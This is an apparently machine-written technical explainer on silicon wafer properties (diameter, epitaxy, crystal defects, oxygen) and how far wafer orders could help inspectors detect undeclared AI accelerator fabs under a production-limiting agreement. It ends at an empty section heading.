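# Silicon Wafer Specifications as a Signal of Undeclared AI Chip Production

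## Silicon wafers, chip types and the monitoring question

A silicon wafer is a thin disc of single-crystal silicon on which manufacturers build integrated circuits, often hundreds of chips at a time. Chip factories (fabs) buy blank wafers from specialist suppliers to a written specification that sets the diameter, thickness, flatness, surface defects, oxygen content and surface layer. Different chips need different values, so an order for blank wafers gives some indication of what the buyer plans to make. An international agreement limiting the production of AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, would need inspectors to find undeclared factories, and this information could help them.

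### From sand to blank wafer

Silicon starts as quartz, which smelters reduce with carbon to a solid of about 99% purity. Electronics requires impurity levels in the parts per billion, which in practice means converting the silicon to a gas and purifying it. According to MKS, a maker of equipment for chip factories, silicon reacts with hydrogen chloride at about 300°C (Si + 3HCl → SiHCl₃ + H₂), and about 90% of the resulting gas is trichlorosilane, which is then purified by repeated distillation. In a heated reactor, the trichlorosilane is diluted with hydrogen and deposits solid silicon. This polysilicon is extremely pure, but it consists of many small crystals pointing in different directions, and transistors need to be built on one continuous crystal.

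The Czochralski process supplies that crystal. As Siltronic, a German wafer maker, describes it, the grower melts polysilicon in a quartz crucible, adds a trace of a dopant such as boron or phosphorus to set the electrical resistance, dips a pencil-thin seed crystal into the melt, and draws it slowly upward while turning it. Silicon freezes onto the seed in the same crystal orientation and forms a heavy cylinder called an ingot. The pulling speed and how the ingot cools largely determine which defects the crystal contains. The crucible wall slowly dissolves during growth, which leaves oxygen in the crystal. Makers of power devices often want crystals grown by the float-zone method, in which an induction coil melts the lower end of a polysilicon rod and no crucible touches the silicon.

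The remaining work is mostly machining. The wafer maker grinds the ingot to its exact diameter, cuts a notch that marks the crystal's orientation, and pushes the ingot through a web of fine wire that slices it into hundreds of wafers at once, each a little under a millimetre thick. Grinding wheels round off the brittle edges. A laser writes a code on each wafer, normally giving the supplier, some technical data and an individual number. Lapping, a slow abrasion between two counter-rotating plates, takes about ten micrometres off each face. Etching then removes the remaining damage, and polishing gives the surface a mirror finish and makes it flatter. Suppliers usually polish wafers of 200mm and below on one side, and 300mm wafers on both. Some wafers then receive a heat treatment or an extra layer.

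The supplier then measures the wafers and packs them so that the customer can put them straight into production. SEMI (2026), the industry association that publishes wafer standards, notes in M49, its guide to measuring wafer geometry, that customers specify the parameters and that these usually form part of a certificate of compliance. The supplier and the buyer therefore hold a paper trail from a numbered wafer to a certificate. Outsiders may find it hard to see, since *Silicon Crystal Growth and Wafer Production*, a set of lecture notes from Kiel University, describes wafer making as "a closely guarded secret".

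### Polished, epitaxial, annealed and silicon-on-insulator wafers

A polished wafer is the product of these steps, with nothing added. An epitaxial wafer is a polished wafer on which the supplier has grown a thin layer of single-crystal silicon from a gas. The layer has far fewer surface imperfections than the wafer beneath it, and the supplier can give it different electrical properties.

An annealed wafer is a polished wafer that the supplier has baked in argon or hydrogen. The heat removes tiny pits where voids in the crystal meet the surface. Engineers call these pits crystal-originated particles, or COPs, because automatic particle scanners found them first. *Wafer Solutions*, the product pages of the large Taiwanese supplier GlobalWafers, lists an argon-annealed wafer with a pit-free zone at least 10 micrometres deep. This is more than enough for the transistors, which sit in the top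 fraction of a micrometre.

Silicon-on-insulator (SOI) wafers have a thin film of silicon on a buried layer of oxide, which isolates the transistors from the body of the wafer. SEMI's M71 standard for SOI wafers in large-scale logic covers wafers made by implanting oxygen into a wafer or by bonding two wafers and transferring a layer from one to the other. The silicon film on a 300mm wafer may be 8 to 300nm thick.

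These categories are less distinct in commercial use. *Front End Processes* (2011), a chapter of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (the industry's forecast of its technical needs), treats annealed wafers as a form of polished wafer, along with wafers from crystals grown so carefully that the pits hardly form. The word "polished" in a purchase record can therefore mean any of three different products, and the price alone may not show which.

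### What a process name means

Chip makers sell their manufacturing processes under names such as 5nm, but no part of a 5nm transistor has to measure five nanometres. The names once had a physical meaning. The roadmap's engineers recall in EDACafe (2020) that from 1992 the official measure was the half-pitch of the tightest metal wiring, which is half the distance at which the lines repeat. At that time the half-pitch was nearly the same as the length of the transistor's gate, the electrode that switches it on and off. Under marketing pressure in the 1990s, companies began to average the half-pitch with the gate length. Some later used the gate dimension alone, and the name eventually became just a label.

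EEJournal's *No More Nanometers* reports that node names last matched physical dimensions in about 1997 and have since been off by up to nearly a factor of two, in either direction. One process sold as 10nm had gates 18nm long. For the 5nm generation, the roadmap's successor projected in 2021 that gates would repeat every 51nm and the tightest metal lines every 30nm. These two distances, the contacted gate pitch and the metal pitch, limit how small a logic transistor can be, and *The Node Is Nonsense* presents them as a better measure than the node name. Siltronic's *Annual Report 2025* still describes nodes as the smallest structures on a chip, "just a few nanometers in size".

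A process name indicates a rough generation and the order of generations within one company, but comparing names across companies is misleading. EEJournal rates Intel's 10nm process as roughly equivalent to the 7nm processes of Samsung and TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer. In 2021 Intel renamed a version of its 10nm process "Intel 7". An agreement covering "7nm and below" would have excluded that process before the change and included it afterward because of a marketing decision. "Leading-edge logic" here means processor-type chips made at processes sold as 7nm or below, so the term has the same weakness. A treaty would do better to specify pitches.

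### Logic, memory and legacy chips

Leading-edge logic includes the processors in phones, laptops and servers, as well as the computing part of AI accelerators. DRAM and NAND flash are two kinds of memory. DRAM is working memory that stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor, and the chip must keep refreshing the charge because it leaks away. NAND flash is used for storage, and its cells trap charge and hold it without power. NAND makers increase density mainly by stacking more layers of cells, so they depend less on printing the finest possible lines. DRAM makers do print very fine features, but they use their own names for process generations (1a, 1b, 1c), so a threshold in logic nanometres does not apply to them.

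Here, legacy chips are those made at processes of 28nm and above, on 200mm or 300mm wafers. They include most microcontrollers, power regulators, sensors and display drivers, and nearly every car and appliance depends on them. Logic sold at 10nm to 22nm falls into neither category, though part of an accelerator may be made at these processes.

### The silicon in one accelerator

An AI accelerator is a package that joins one or more large logic dies (single chips cut from a wafer) to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Four kinds of silicon go into it, and they start from different wafers.

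The logic die does the arithmetic. It is made on a leading-edge process, usually starting from an epitaxial wafer, and its area is typically near 800mm², close to the largest a lithography scanner can print in one exposure. Each HBM stack contains eight, twelve or more DRAM dies, which are thinned and connected by copper-filled holes through the silicon. DRAM makers normally start from polished wafers. Each stack sits on a base die, which routes signals between the memory and the processor. Memory makers long produced base dies on their own DRAM lines, but SK Hynix and Samsung moved to logic processes for HBM4, the generation introduced in 2025, and TSMC has offered base dies at processes sold as 12nm and 5nm. In many designs, the logic die and HBM stacks sit on an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense wiring and no transistors, which older equipment can produce. Some newer packages replace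 most of the interposer with small silicon bridges set in an organic material.

Most of the silicon in an accelerator is memory. Suppose an accelerator has one 800mm² logic die and four stacks of twelve DRAM dies, each about 110mm². The DRAM totals 48 × 110 = 5,280mm², the four base dies add 440mm², and an interposer just large enough to carry the logic die and the stacks adds 1,240mm². Of the total 7,760mm², DRAM accounts for about 68% and the logic die for about 10%. These are round numbers that leave out dies lost to defects and at the wafer's edge, but even sizable corrections would not change the proportions much.

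The interposer and the memory do not need unusual wafers either. The product page *300 mm polished silicon wafers*, from the Finnish supplier Okmetic, lists a single pit-free polished grade as suitable for DRAM, NAND flash, power-management chips, carrier wafers and silicon with through-holes, which HBM stacks and interposers use. A buyer of that grade could be making accelerator parts, phone memory or battery controllers.

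### Who writes a wafer specification

SEMI's standard for polished wafers, M1, supplies the template for wafer specifications. It dates from 1978, and the current revision is SEMI (2024). M1 gives standard dimensions for many wafer categories, ordering information, and references to the test methods suppliers and buyers should use to measure oxygen, resistivity, flatness and other properties. It also covers the polished substrates used to make epitaxial, annealed and SOI wafers, but those finished wafers have their own standards. The stated reason for standardizing dimensions is to let fabs use common processing equipment, so the standardized properties are deliberately the same across the industry.

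M1 doesn't cover the generations a monitor would most like to know about. Its guides for 300mm wafers include the 32, 22 and 16nm generations, but nothing finer. M49 recommends measuring equipment for generations down to 3nm, but SEMI describes wafer specifications below 16nm as "customer specific" and leaves supplier and customer to agree the values.

M62 is the template for epitaxial wafers. The November 2025 revision (SEMI, 2025) defines inspection procedures and acceptance criteria, includes an order form, and sets limits for certain surface defects and for variations in the epitaxial layer's thickness and doping. It covers wafers for integrated circuits, with layers up to 25 micrometres thick, and wafers for discrete devices (single components such as power transistors), which have thicker layers and finished features generally larger than a micrometre. SEMI adds guides for circuits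 at advanced design rules but labels them suggestions, since the device and process design determine what the wafer must be. A fab with a new process therefore writes its own values into SEMI's form, usually after long joint work with its suppliers, so an inspector cannot look up a "5nm grade" in any public standard.

How does anyone arrive at a value? The method in the old industry roadmap is instructive, even though its numbers are out of date. ITRS set each limit so that the property in question would cost no more than 1% of leading-edge chip yield, the share of chips that work. For defects the engineers mostly used a Poisson model. If defects that kill a chip fall at random with density D, and the chip has area A, the fraction of chips that escape is

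Y = e^(−DA)

Setting Y to 0.99 gives D ≈ 0.01/A. A 1cm² chip can then tolerate about 0.01 killing defects per square centimetre, or roughly seven on a 300mm wafer. An 8cm² accelerator die can tolerate about 0.00126 per square centimetre, or fewer than one on the whole wafer. Large dies therefore need cleaner wafers than small ones made with the same process, although server processors can also be very large. The roadmap also assumed that losses from different properties are independent, so if ten properties were all at their limits, about 90% of the chips (0.99¹⁰) would work.

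The engineers conceded that validation of the yield models "remains elusive" after forty years of chip making, and they advised against demanding the best wafer that instruments can verify when a cheaper one would give nearly the same yield. So a specification limit marks the point where a worse wafer begins to cost the buyer money. A fab whose wafers miss the limit will usually still produce chips, but fewer of them.

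### The monitoring question

Suppose an agreement caps the number of AI accelerators its parties may produce and requires them to report every factory that makes them. One party builds a plant without reporting it. The plant must still buy blank wafers, and few companies can supply good ones. Siltronic, one of the five largest makers, estimates that those five meet roughly 75% of world demand. An inspector with access to suppliers' order books would want to know whether any entry could reveal the plant, or at least suggest where to look.

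A wafer property that advanced chips require is weak evidence of AI chip production if many other chips require it too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five of 100 fabs make accelerators. All five buy 300mm wafers, but so do 60 of the other 95, so a 300mm order raises the chance that the buyer makes accelerators from 5% to just under 8%. If all five accelerator fabs but only one other fab ordered wafers with a certain property, an order for them would raise the chance to five in six. In general, seeing a property multiplies the odds that the buyer makes accelerators by the rate at which accelerator makers order it divided by the rate at which other fabs do.

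A wafer property that AI chips require is useful even if many other chips share it, because an inspector can rule out fabs that don't buy wafers with that property. In the example, this clears the 35 fabs that buy nothing larger than 200mm. To accuse a fab, the inspector needs a property that is nearly exclusive to AI chips.

Suppliers' catalogues suggest that few wafer properties are exclusive to one type of chip. GlobalWafers recommends the same defect-free polished wafer, sold as Optia, for processors and for memory, and epitaxial wafers for processors, flash memory and power devices. Siltronic's *Special products* describes one crystal grade as "ideal for state-of-the-art CMOS technologies and memory chips" (CMOS is the standard transistor technology for logic). But catalogues show what a supplier recommends, which may differ from what customers order, and parts of the GlobalWafers page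 are clearly old. Two customers can also buy the same grade with quite different limits on flatness or particles, which a catalogue would not show. If any value does distinguish chip types, it is most likely among those customer-specific limits, which nobody publishes.

Combining wafer properties easily separates a leading-edge fab from a maker of washing-machine controllers, but does little to separate AI chip production from other leading-edge production. Few fabs may want 300mm diameter, an epitaxial layer and extreme flatness together, and those that do are largely makers of leading-edge logic, which order this combination for all their products. Siltronic's three largest customers in 2025 were Intel, Samsung and TSMC, and Samsung makes both memory and logic. A fab with a legitimate business in phone processors can use the same wafers to make accelerators.

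## Why immersion and EUV scanners use 300mm wafers

Diameter is the easiest wafer property to check, since an inspector needs only a ruler. It is informative because the lithography scanners that print the finest circuit patterns work with wafers 300mm across.

### How a scanner prints a wafer

Before each exposure, the fab coats the wafer with photoresist, a film that becomes soluble where light strikes it. The scanner projects light through a mask, a plate carrying one layer's pattern at four times its final size, and a lens shrinks the image onto the resist. A developer liquid dissolves the exposed resist, and etching cuts into the material the resist no longer protects. The fab strips the remaining resist, deposits new material and repeats the process dozens of times for an advanced chip.

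No lens can project a sharp enough image over a whole wafer, so current scanners expose at most 26mm by 33mm at a time, an area called a field. This 858mm² limit keeps the logic die in an accelerator to around 800mm². At any moment, light falls only on a narrow slit. The mask and the wafer move past the slit in opposite directions, the mask four times as fast, until the whole field has been exposed. The stage then moves the wafer to the next field. Nikon's *NSR-S636E*, a current immersion scanner, processes at least 280 wafers an hour with 96 fields on each, or about 13 seconds per wafer and 0.13 seconds per field, including the time to swap wafers. The 96 fields add up to more than the area of the wafer because the outermost ones extend past its edge.

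The finest half-pitch that a scanner can print in one exposure is

R = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, is the refractive index of the medium between the lens and the wafer, multiplied by the sine of the largest angle from the vertical at which light reaches the wafer. The factor k₁ depends on the mask, the illumination and the resist, and cannot go below 0.25. In a "dry" scanner the medium is air, which has an index of almost exactly 1, so the NA must be below 1. The best dry scanners reach about 0.93 and, with 193nm light, print a half-pitch of about 65nm.

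An immersion scanner puts water between the lens and the wafer. Water's refractive index of about 1.44 at this wavelength lets NA rise to 1.35. With k₁ at 0.266, the formula gives 0.266 × 193 / 1.35 = 38nm. Water also gives a greater depth of focus, the range of surface heights over which the image stays usable, than dry imaging at similar resolution. *ASML Ships TWINSCAN XT:1900i Lithography System for Volume Production* (2007), a press release from the Dutch company that dominates the scanner market, describes a scanner already on sale with an NA of 1.35. No production immersion scanner has had a higher NA since.

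Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners shorten the wavelength instead, to 13.5nm. Air and glass both absorb this light, so the scanner works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses, and the mask is also a mirror. According to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*, its NXE machines have an NA of 0.33 and resolve 13nm. ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE:5200B*, with an NA of 0.55, resolves 8nm. The tightest metal lines that the industry projected for the 5nm generation repeat every 30nm, a half-pitch of 15nm. An NXE machine can print them in one exposure, but an immersion scanner's resolution is far too coarse to do so.

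Immersion can still reach finer pitches if the fab prints one layer in parts, which is called multiple patterning. Two exposures that each print every second line can in principle halve the pitch from 76nm to 38nm, if the second set of lines lands accurately between the first. Engineers call this placement error overlay, and Nikon's current immersion scanners hold it to about 2nm.

### Why the machine fits one diameter

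A silicon wafer 300mm across and 0.775mm thick bends easily. Inside the scanner it lies on a wafer table, or chuck, a plate with thousands of tiny pins, and suction pulls it down until it takes on the table's shape. Suction doesn't work in a vacuum, so EUV scanners clamp the wafer electrostatically. The table has to support the wafer right out to the rim, and small errors in the table end up in the printed image. *Starting Materials and Functional Layers for The 2005 International Technology Roadmap* (Huff, Myers et al., 2005) singles out the design of the chuck near its edge as affecting whether the image is in focus there, and notes that wear in the fab worsens the problem. Two decades later, the main new feature of ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2150i* is a diamond wafer table that keeps its overlay without regular maintenance.

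Immersion scanners, unlike dry scanners, must keep a small pool of water between the last lens element and the wafer. A hood around the lens element holds the water in place while the wafer moves quickly underneath. When the scanner exposes a field at the wafer's edge, part of the water moves off the wafer, so the table has a surrounding surface level with the top of the wafer and separated from it by only a narrow gap. A 200mm wafer placed in the middle would leave a gap 50mm wide and more than half a millimetre deep. The water would break up each time it crossed this gap, and escaped droplets cause defects. ASML redesigned the hood for its *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* to lose less water for this reason. A standard 200mm wafer is also only 0.725mm thick, so it would sit 0.05mm too low.

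The measuring side would be easier to change. ASML (2003) announced the first immersion scanner with two stages, one dry and one wet. On the dry stage, sensors locate the alignment marks and map the surface height of one wafer while the machine exposes another under water on the wet stage. A smaller wafer would need a different map of marks and fields. The robots that load the wafers and the sealed boxes that carry them would also have to change.

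A 200mm immersion scanner is possible, but it would have had no buyers, because by the time immersion scanners were ready for volume production, the customers who needed them were moving to 300mm. Dry scanners of both sizes exist, and Nikon's *NSR-S215D* can take either size as an option. Manufacturers can also redesign the wafer stage. Design News' *Tomorrow's Lithography* listed a new type of stage among the three main components of a kit that ASML sold for converting one of its dry scanners to immersion.

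Chipmakers moved to 300mm wafers because larger wafers are cheaper per chip. Huff and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that when wafer area more than doubles, tool costs rise by only 30–40%. Going from 200mm to 300mm multiplies the area by 2.25, so the equipment cost per unit of area should fall to about 1.35 / 2.25 = 60% of its 200mm level. The trade magazine Semiconductor Digest also gave a figure of roughly 60% for plants of equal output, and reported that Intel spent $1 billion less on 300mm capacity in 2004 than equivalent 200mm capacity would have cost. Toolmakers had by then spent nearly $12 billion on developing 300mm equipment, so they had little interest in designing the newest machines for both wafer sizes.

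Large dies gain even more than the average. An approximate formula for the number of whole dies of area A on a wafer of diameter d is

N ≈ πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A)

where the second term allows for dies that the round edge cuts off. For an 800mm² accelerator die, N is about 65 on a 300mm wafer and about 24 on a 200mm wafer. The smaller wafer has 44% of the area and yields only 36% of the dies.

### What ASML and Nikon sell

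ASML and the Japanese firm Nikon are the established suppliers of immersion scanners, and only ASML sells EUV scanners. Their product descriptions are consistent with both types using 300mm wafers. ASML's *DUV lithography systems*, which covers every scanner using 193nm light or longer, mentions 200mm wafers only for dry machines. Nikon lists 300mm as the only wafer size for its NSR-S636E immersion scanner. Nikon's *Products archive* gives throughput on 300mm wafers for its first production immersion model, the NSR-S609B. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D* is an EUV scanner on a platform that ASML describes as exposing 300mm wafers.

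| Scanner | Light | Finest half-pitch | Wafer size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML NXE:3600D | 13.5nm, vacuum | 13nm | 300mm |
| ASML NXT:2050i | 193nm, water | 38nm | 300mm |
| Nikon NSR-S636E | 193nm, water | 38nm | 300mm |
| Nikon NSR-S609B (discontinued) | 193nm, water | 55nm | 300mm |
| ASML XT:860N | 248nm, air | 110nm | 200mm or 300mm |
| Nikon NSR-S215D | 248nm, air | 110nm | 200mm or 300mm |

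For a few machines, the evidence is indirect. ASML's descriptions of the NXT:2150i and the EXE:5200B don't include a wafer diameter. ASML offers packages that upgrade any NXT machine to the latest technology, which would make little sense if the newest one used a different wafer size. The EXE machines share a bottom module, including the wafer handler, with ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E*, a 300mm machine.

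Neither company appears to have ever offered a 200mm immersion scanner. CAE Online's second-hand listing *Used NIKON NSR S609B #9268994 for sale* is an apparent exception, as it describes that Nikon scanner as an 8-inch (200mm) machine. The listing is almost certainly wrong, since Nikon's own figures are for 300mm and the dealer also wrongly calls the machine a stepper for making photomasks. Someone tracking used scanners through dealers' databases would encounter such errors and should not rely on the wafer-size field.

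Laboratories put small wafers in 300mm scanners by mounting them on carriers, which are 300mm wafers with the small wafer either set into a recess or bonded on top. The carrier adds unevenness under the small wafer, and the rim of the recess recreates the moat problem on a smaller scale. No chip maker appears to use carriers for volume production on immersion or EUV scanners. A covert plant would have little reason to try, because 300mm wafers are so common that buying them attracts less attention than an improvised carrier would.

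### The rest of the factory and the 450mm plan

Even if a fab obtained a 200mm immersion scanner, it would have trouble equipping the rest of the line. In a plasma etcher, the electrode, the gas inlet above the wafer and the ring around its edge must match the wafer's diameter to keep the plasma uniform up to the rim. Deposition chambers have the same constraint. The most advanced of these tools, and of the machines that inspect wafers for defects between steps, come only in 300mm versions because the chips that need them are made only on 300mm lines. ITRS also linked the move to 300mm with advanced lines increasingly depositing and heat-treating the layers of the transistor gate one wafer at a time, rather than in batches as older lines had.

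Tools for 300mm and 200mm wafers also differ in their software and mechanical connections. Semiconductor Digest's *The reasonably good status of 300mm wafer-processing tools* quotes an engineer who measured the printed standards and found the 300mm software documents five times as thick as those for 200mm. Fabs that process 200mm wafers run mature machines, and Semiconductor Digest's *≤200mm semiconductor manufacturing is here to stay* reports that they often buy second-hand equipment from refurbishers.

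The industry once expected to move from 300mm to 450mm wafers for the same economic reasons, since the area would again grow by a factor of 2.25. In 2011, ITRS listed 450mm wafers, aimed at production in 2014, among its difficult challenges and said preparations were already several years behind. It also expressed doubt that wafer makers could scale up their existing methods at an acceptable cost. Huff and colleagues had warned in 2005 of a "severe financial crisis for silicon and equipment suppliers", who would have to pay for the development while chip makers collected most of the savings. ASML paused its 450mm work in late 2013, and a chip makers' consortium testing 450mm tools in Albany, New York, wound down a few years later.

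A move to 450mm wafers would have helped monitoring. The first 450mm fabs would have been enormous plants making leading-edge logic and memory, so for some years only a very small group of buyers would have ordered 450mm blanks. Today the largest wafers in volume production are 300mm, and they have been for over twenty years, long enough for many ordinary products to move to that size.

### How far 200mm production reached

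All 200mm scanners are dry, which fairly clearly limits them to the 65nm generation and older. Bernie Wood of Nikon Precision told Design News in the early days of immersion that going below 65nm takes a numerical aperture above 1.0. Dry scanners cannot reach that.

In practice, most 200mm fabs stopped earlier. *200mm Demand Surges*, by the wafer distributor SVMI, lists their range as 350nm to 90nm and their products as analog chips, display drivers, power management chips and radio chips. Huff and colleagues noted in 2005 that many chip makers had announced 90nm production on 200mm wafers, "and potentially beyond". Six years later, ITRS confirmed that 200mm wafers were still used beyond the 90nm generation in some instances. It added that such wafers need polishing on both sides to be flat enough, and that both suppliers and users would have to invest to make this possible.

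Suppliers normally polish 200mm wafers on one side, so a large order for double-side-polished 200mm wafers could come from a fab working near the limit of its equipment. It could equally come from a maker of micromechanical sensors, which polishes both sides for other reasons.

Two or four dry exposures could in theory produce lines as fine as one immersion exposure, or finer, but overlay error makes this way around the limit very unattractive. Nikon specifies the NSR-S215D's overlay at 15nm, about seven times worse than that of its immersion scanners. At the pitches of a 5nm process, that error is as wide as the lines themselves. Some multiple patterning techniques avoid one alignment step by forming the extra lines from the edges of the first pattern, but the fab must still align the cuts in those lines and every layer above them.

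### What the diameter of an order reveals

A 200mm order is good evidence that the buyer is not making leading-edge logic. SVMI counts more than 200 fabs running 200mm wafers, and an inspector looking for undeclared accelerator production could give all of them low priority. These fabs are older but still important. Speakers at a conference covered by Semiconductor Digest estimated that 60–80% of the chips in a smartphone or tablet come from wafers of 200mm or smaller.

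One remaining gap is that a 200mm fab could make 90nm chips that multiply matrices, and enough of them could train a model. These chips would have dozens of times fewer transistors per square millimetre than 7nm chips and would use far more power for the same work. The parties to an agreement would have to decide whether to count them.

A 300mm order reveals much less. I-Connect007's *200mm Fabs Thriving; SEMI’s Updated 200mm Fab Report Now Available* attributes the fall in 200mm capacity between 2007 and 2009 partly to the financial crisis and partly to the move of memory and processor production to 300mm fabs. Installed 300mm capacity overtook 200mm capacity in 2008, according to the blog of Cadence, a chip-design software maker. Nearly all DRAM, NAND flash and large image sensors now start on 300mm wafers, as does most logic between 65nm and 28nm. Some makers of power chips have also moved.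 Cadence notes that a 300mm fab needs about 50,000 wafers a month to be economical, more than many of these products can use, but a state that builds a secret plant can ignore that threshold.

Roughly 70–75% of the world's silicon wafer area is 300mm, or about eight million wafers a month. This is an estimate because the quarterly total that SEMI (2026) publishes, 3,573 million square inches for the second quarter of 2026, combines all diameters. I-Connect007 reported a SEMI forecast that 200mm capacity would reach almost 5.7 million wafers a month by 2020. At 48.7 square inches each, that many wafers would come to about 830 million square inches a quarter, or 23% of the total. Smaller diameters account for perhaps another few percent, and the rest is 300mm. The calculation mixes an old capacity forecast with current shipments, but the errors partly cancel because 200mm fabs have expanded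 since then and have not been running full. Siltronic described 200mm demand as weak throughout 2025.

World capacity for leading-edge logic, at 7nm and below, is probably around one million wafers a month, which would be about an eighth of all 300mm wafers and 9% of all silicon area. These figures are rough, but leading-edge logic would remain a minority of 300mm demand even if the true capacity were twice as high.

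All the main silicon in an accelerator starts on 300mm wafers, and so does about 70% of other silicon. Learning that a batch of silicon comes from 300mm wafers therefore multiplies the odds that it will go into accelerators by only 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4.

Knowing which type of scanner the wafers are for would make them a somewhat better signal of AI chip production, but neither type is used only for accelerators. Immersion scanners are also used for older processes. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*, for example, prints layers of intermediate difficulty at both advanced and mature nodes. EUV scanners are much rarer, but ASML sells them for leading-edge DRAM as well as logic, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron all use them for memory.

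A fab without an EUV scanner could still be making AI chips. TSMC made its first 7nm chips in 2018 with immersion scanners alone. AnandTech's *ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner for 7nm and 5nm DUV* reported that GlobalFoundries, an American contract manufacturer, planned to do the same for its first 7nm process. GlobalFoundries abandoned 7nm before volume production. SMIC, China's largest contract manufacturer, cannot buy EUV scanners because of export controls but has made 7nm-class processors for Huawei, including AI accelerators. Someone hiding a plant would probably prefer immersion scanners, since hundreds of them are already used in ordinary 300mm fabs.

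## Crystal defects, surface particles and oxygen content

Two 300mm wafers can look identical even if one has thousands of tiny surface pits and the other has none, or if one contains 50% more oxygen than the other. Wafer orders set limits on pits, stray particles and oxygen. If accelerator makers needed much tighter limits than other chip makers, an inspector would learn more from those limits than from the wafer diameter.

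### Pulling speed and the type of defect

Silicon atoms in a crystal sit on a regular lattice, but close to the melting point of 1412°C, heat knocks some out of place. A vacancy is a lattice site with its atom missing, and an interstitial is an extra silicon atom squeezed between the sites. Kim (2000), in *Silicon-pulling technology for 2000+*, estimates that a crystal at its melting point contains about 10¹⁵ vacancies per cubic centimetre and about 20% fewer interstitials. Silicon has 5 × 10²² atoms per cubic centimetre, so this is about one vacancy for every fifty million atoms.

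Most of these defects disappear as the crystal cools, because an interstitial that meets a vacancy fills it. Kim cites simulations in which about 10% of the more common type and 1% of the other remain at 1200°C. The remaining defects later form clusters, so the condition of the finished wafer depends on which type is left over.

Two processes compete to determine this. The crystal moves upward as it grows and carries both types of defect away from the melt. Vacancies start out more numerous, so this movement alone would leave a surplus of vacancies. Diffusion has the opposite effect. A little above the melt, the two types have already begun to destroy each other, and new defects diffuse up from the hot interface to replace them. Interstitials diffuse about ten times faster than vacancies at these temperatures, so most of the replacements are interstitials. The upward movement is proportional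 to the pulling speed, v, and the diffusion to the temperature gradient in the crystal at the interface, G. The ratio v/G therefore determines the surplus. Vladimir Voronkov published this criterion in 1982:

v/G > ξ leaves vacancies, and v/G < ξ leaves interstitials.

Kim gives the critical value ξ as 0.138 mm² per minute per kelvin. *Advanta Polished Wafer* (2001), a technical note from MEMC, an American wafer maker now part of GlobalWafers, gives 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ cm² per second per kelvin, based on crystals grown at many speeds. That is 0.126 in Kim's units, about 9% lower.

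Different parts of a crystal can fall on opposite sides of the critical value. If the temperature just above the melt falls by 3.0K per millimetre at the centre of the crystal and by 3.6K per millimetre near its surface, which cools faster, Kim's value gives a critical speed of 0.41mm per minute at the centre and 0.50mm per minute at the edge. A crystal pulled at 0.45mm per minute will then have a vacancy-rich core and an interstitial-rich rim. Kim describes wafers with this pattern as typical of the time.

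*Defect reduction and improved gettering in CZ single-crystal silicon* (Furuya, Harada and Park, 2001) divides the range of v/G more finely, because a small surplus of vacancies or interstitials is too dilute to form clusters. Furuya and Harada worked for Mitsubishi's wafer business.

| v/G | Surplus | What forms as the crystal cools | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well above critical | Many vacancies | Voids | 1130–1050°C |
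| Somewhat above | Some vacancies | Tiny oxygen precipitates, which can later cause stacking faults (misplaced layers of atoms) | 1050–850°C |
| Close to critical | A few of either type | No clusters | – |
| Well below critical | Many interstitials | Large dislocations | about 1000°C |

Dislocations that grow from interstitial clusters can extend over several micrometres, while voids are usually less than 0.15 micrometres across. For this reason, wafer makers traditionally pulled crystals fast enough to keep most of the wafer vacancy-rich and accepted the resulting voids.

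The criterion assumes a steady pulling speed. Voigt and Weichmann (2003), in *Relating Microdefects to Growth Conditions in Czochralski Si Crystal Growth*, simulated a 200mm crystal while lowering the speed from about 1mm per minute and then raising it again. The slow period produced an interstitial-rich region, as expected, but the fast-moving interstitials then spread into the vacancy-rich silicon on both sides, which a calculation from v/G alone would miss. A real crystal grown at the same speeds showed a similar pattern. Mechanical stress is another complication. Shirai (2019), in *Interpretation of the Formation Volume of Defects in Crystal Growth*, considers it unresolved whether stress changes the critical value, and Mukaiyama and Sueoka (2023), in *Numerical simulations considering effects of thermal stress and impurities*, included both stress and dopant concentration in their model.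 A wafer maker can use the published ratio to get close to the right conditions, but has to refine them by trial and error for each furnace design.

### How voids become pits

Vacancies gather into voids, which are octahedral because the faces of that shape have the lowest surface energy. Oxygen from the surrounding silicon lines the voids' inner walls with oxide. When the wafer maker slices and polishes the crystal, the new surface cuts through some of the voids and leaves them open as pits known as COPs.

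A flat cut through a crystal with n voids per unit volume, each of width d, crosses about n × d voids per unit area, and each void it crosses leaves a pit. A million voids per cubic centimetre, each 100nm (10⁻⁵cm) wide, would therefore leave about ten pits per square centimetre, or 7,000 on a 300mm wafer. Wafer makers have found counts on roughly this scale. Furuya and colleagues counted about 2,000 defects larger than 65nm on a conventional wafer, and a microscope that traces the surface with a fine tip showed that nearly all of them were pits. A wafer from a crystal grown close to the critical ratio had 21 defects, none of which were pits.

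Chip makers first worried about pits because of the gate oxide, the insulating film between a transistor's gate and the silicon. A film grown over a pit has weak spots and breaks down at a lower voltage. However, *Silicon Wafers for the Mesoscopic Era* (Huff, 2000), a talk by an engineer at the chip makers' research consortium SEMATECH, reports that pits hardly affect the oxide's integrity once it is as thin as about 5nm. Huff also said that the heat treatments before gate formation typically remove the pits near the surface anyway, and questioned whether nearly perfect crystal was worth its cost for polished wafers.

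Buyers of wafers for later chips had new reasons to avoid pits. Transistor fins in a 5nm process repeat about every 30nm, so a single pit 100nm wide can destroy several of them. Pits also show up as dirt on inspection machines, and by 2011 ITRS noted that DRAM makers increasingly needed pit-free wafers to avoid this interference. An article on wafer inspection in Semiconductor Engineering reports evidence that ties surface pits directly to bad memory cells.

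Power transistors handle high voltages and have much thicker gate oxides than processors do, so pits still weaken those oxides. Okmetic's *Low COP wafers (Si and SOI)* advertises wafers with few pits for advanced power chips built without an epitaxial layer. An order for pit-free wafers is therefore not evidence that the buyer is making leading-edge logic.

### Three remedies for pits

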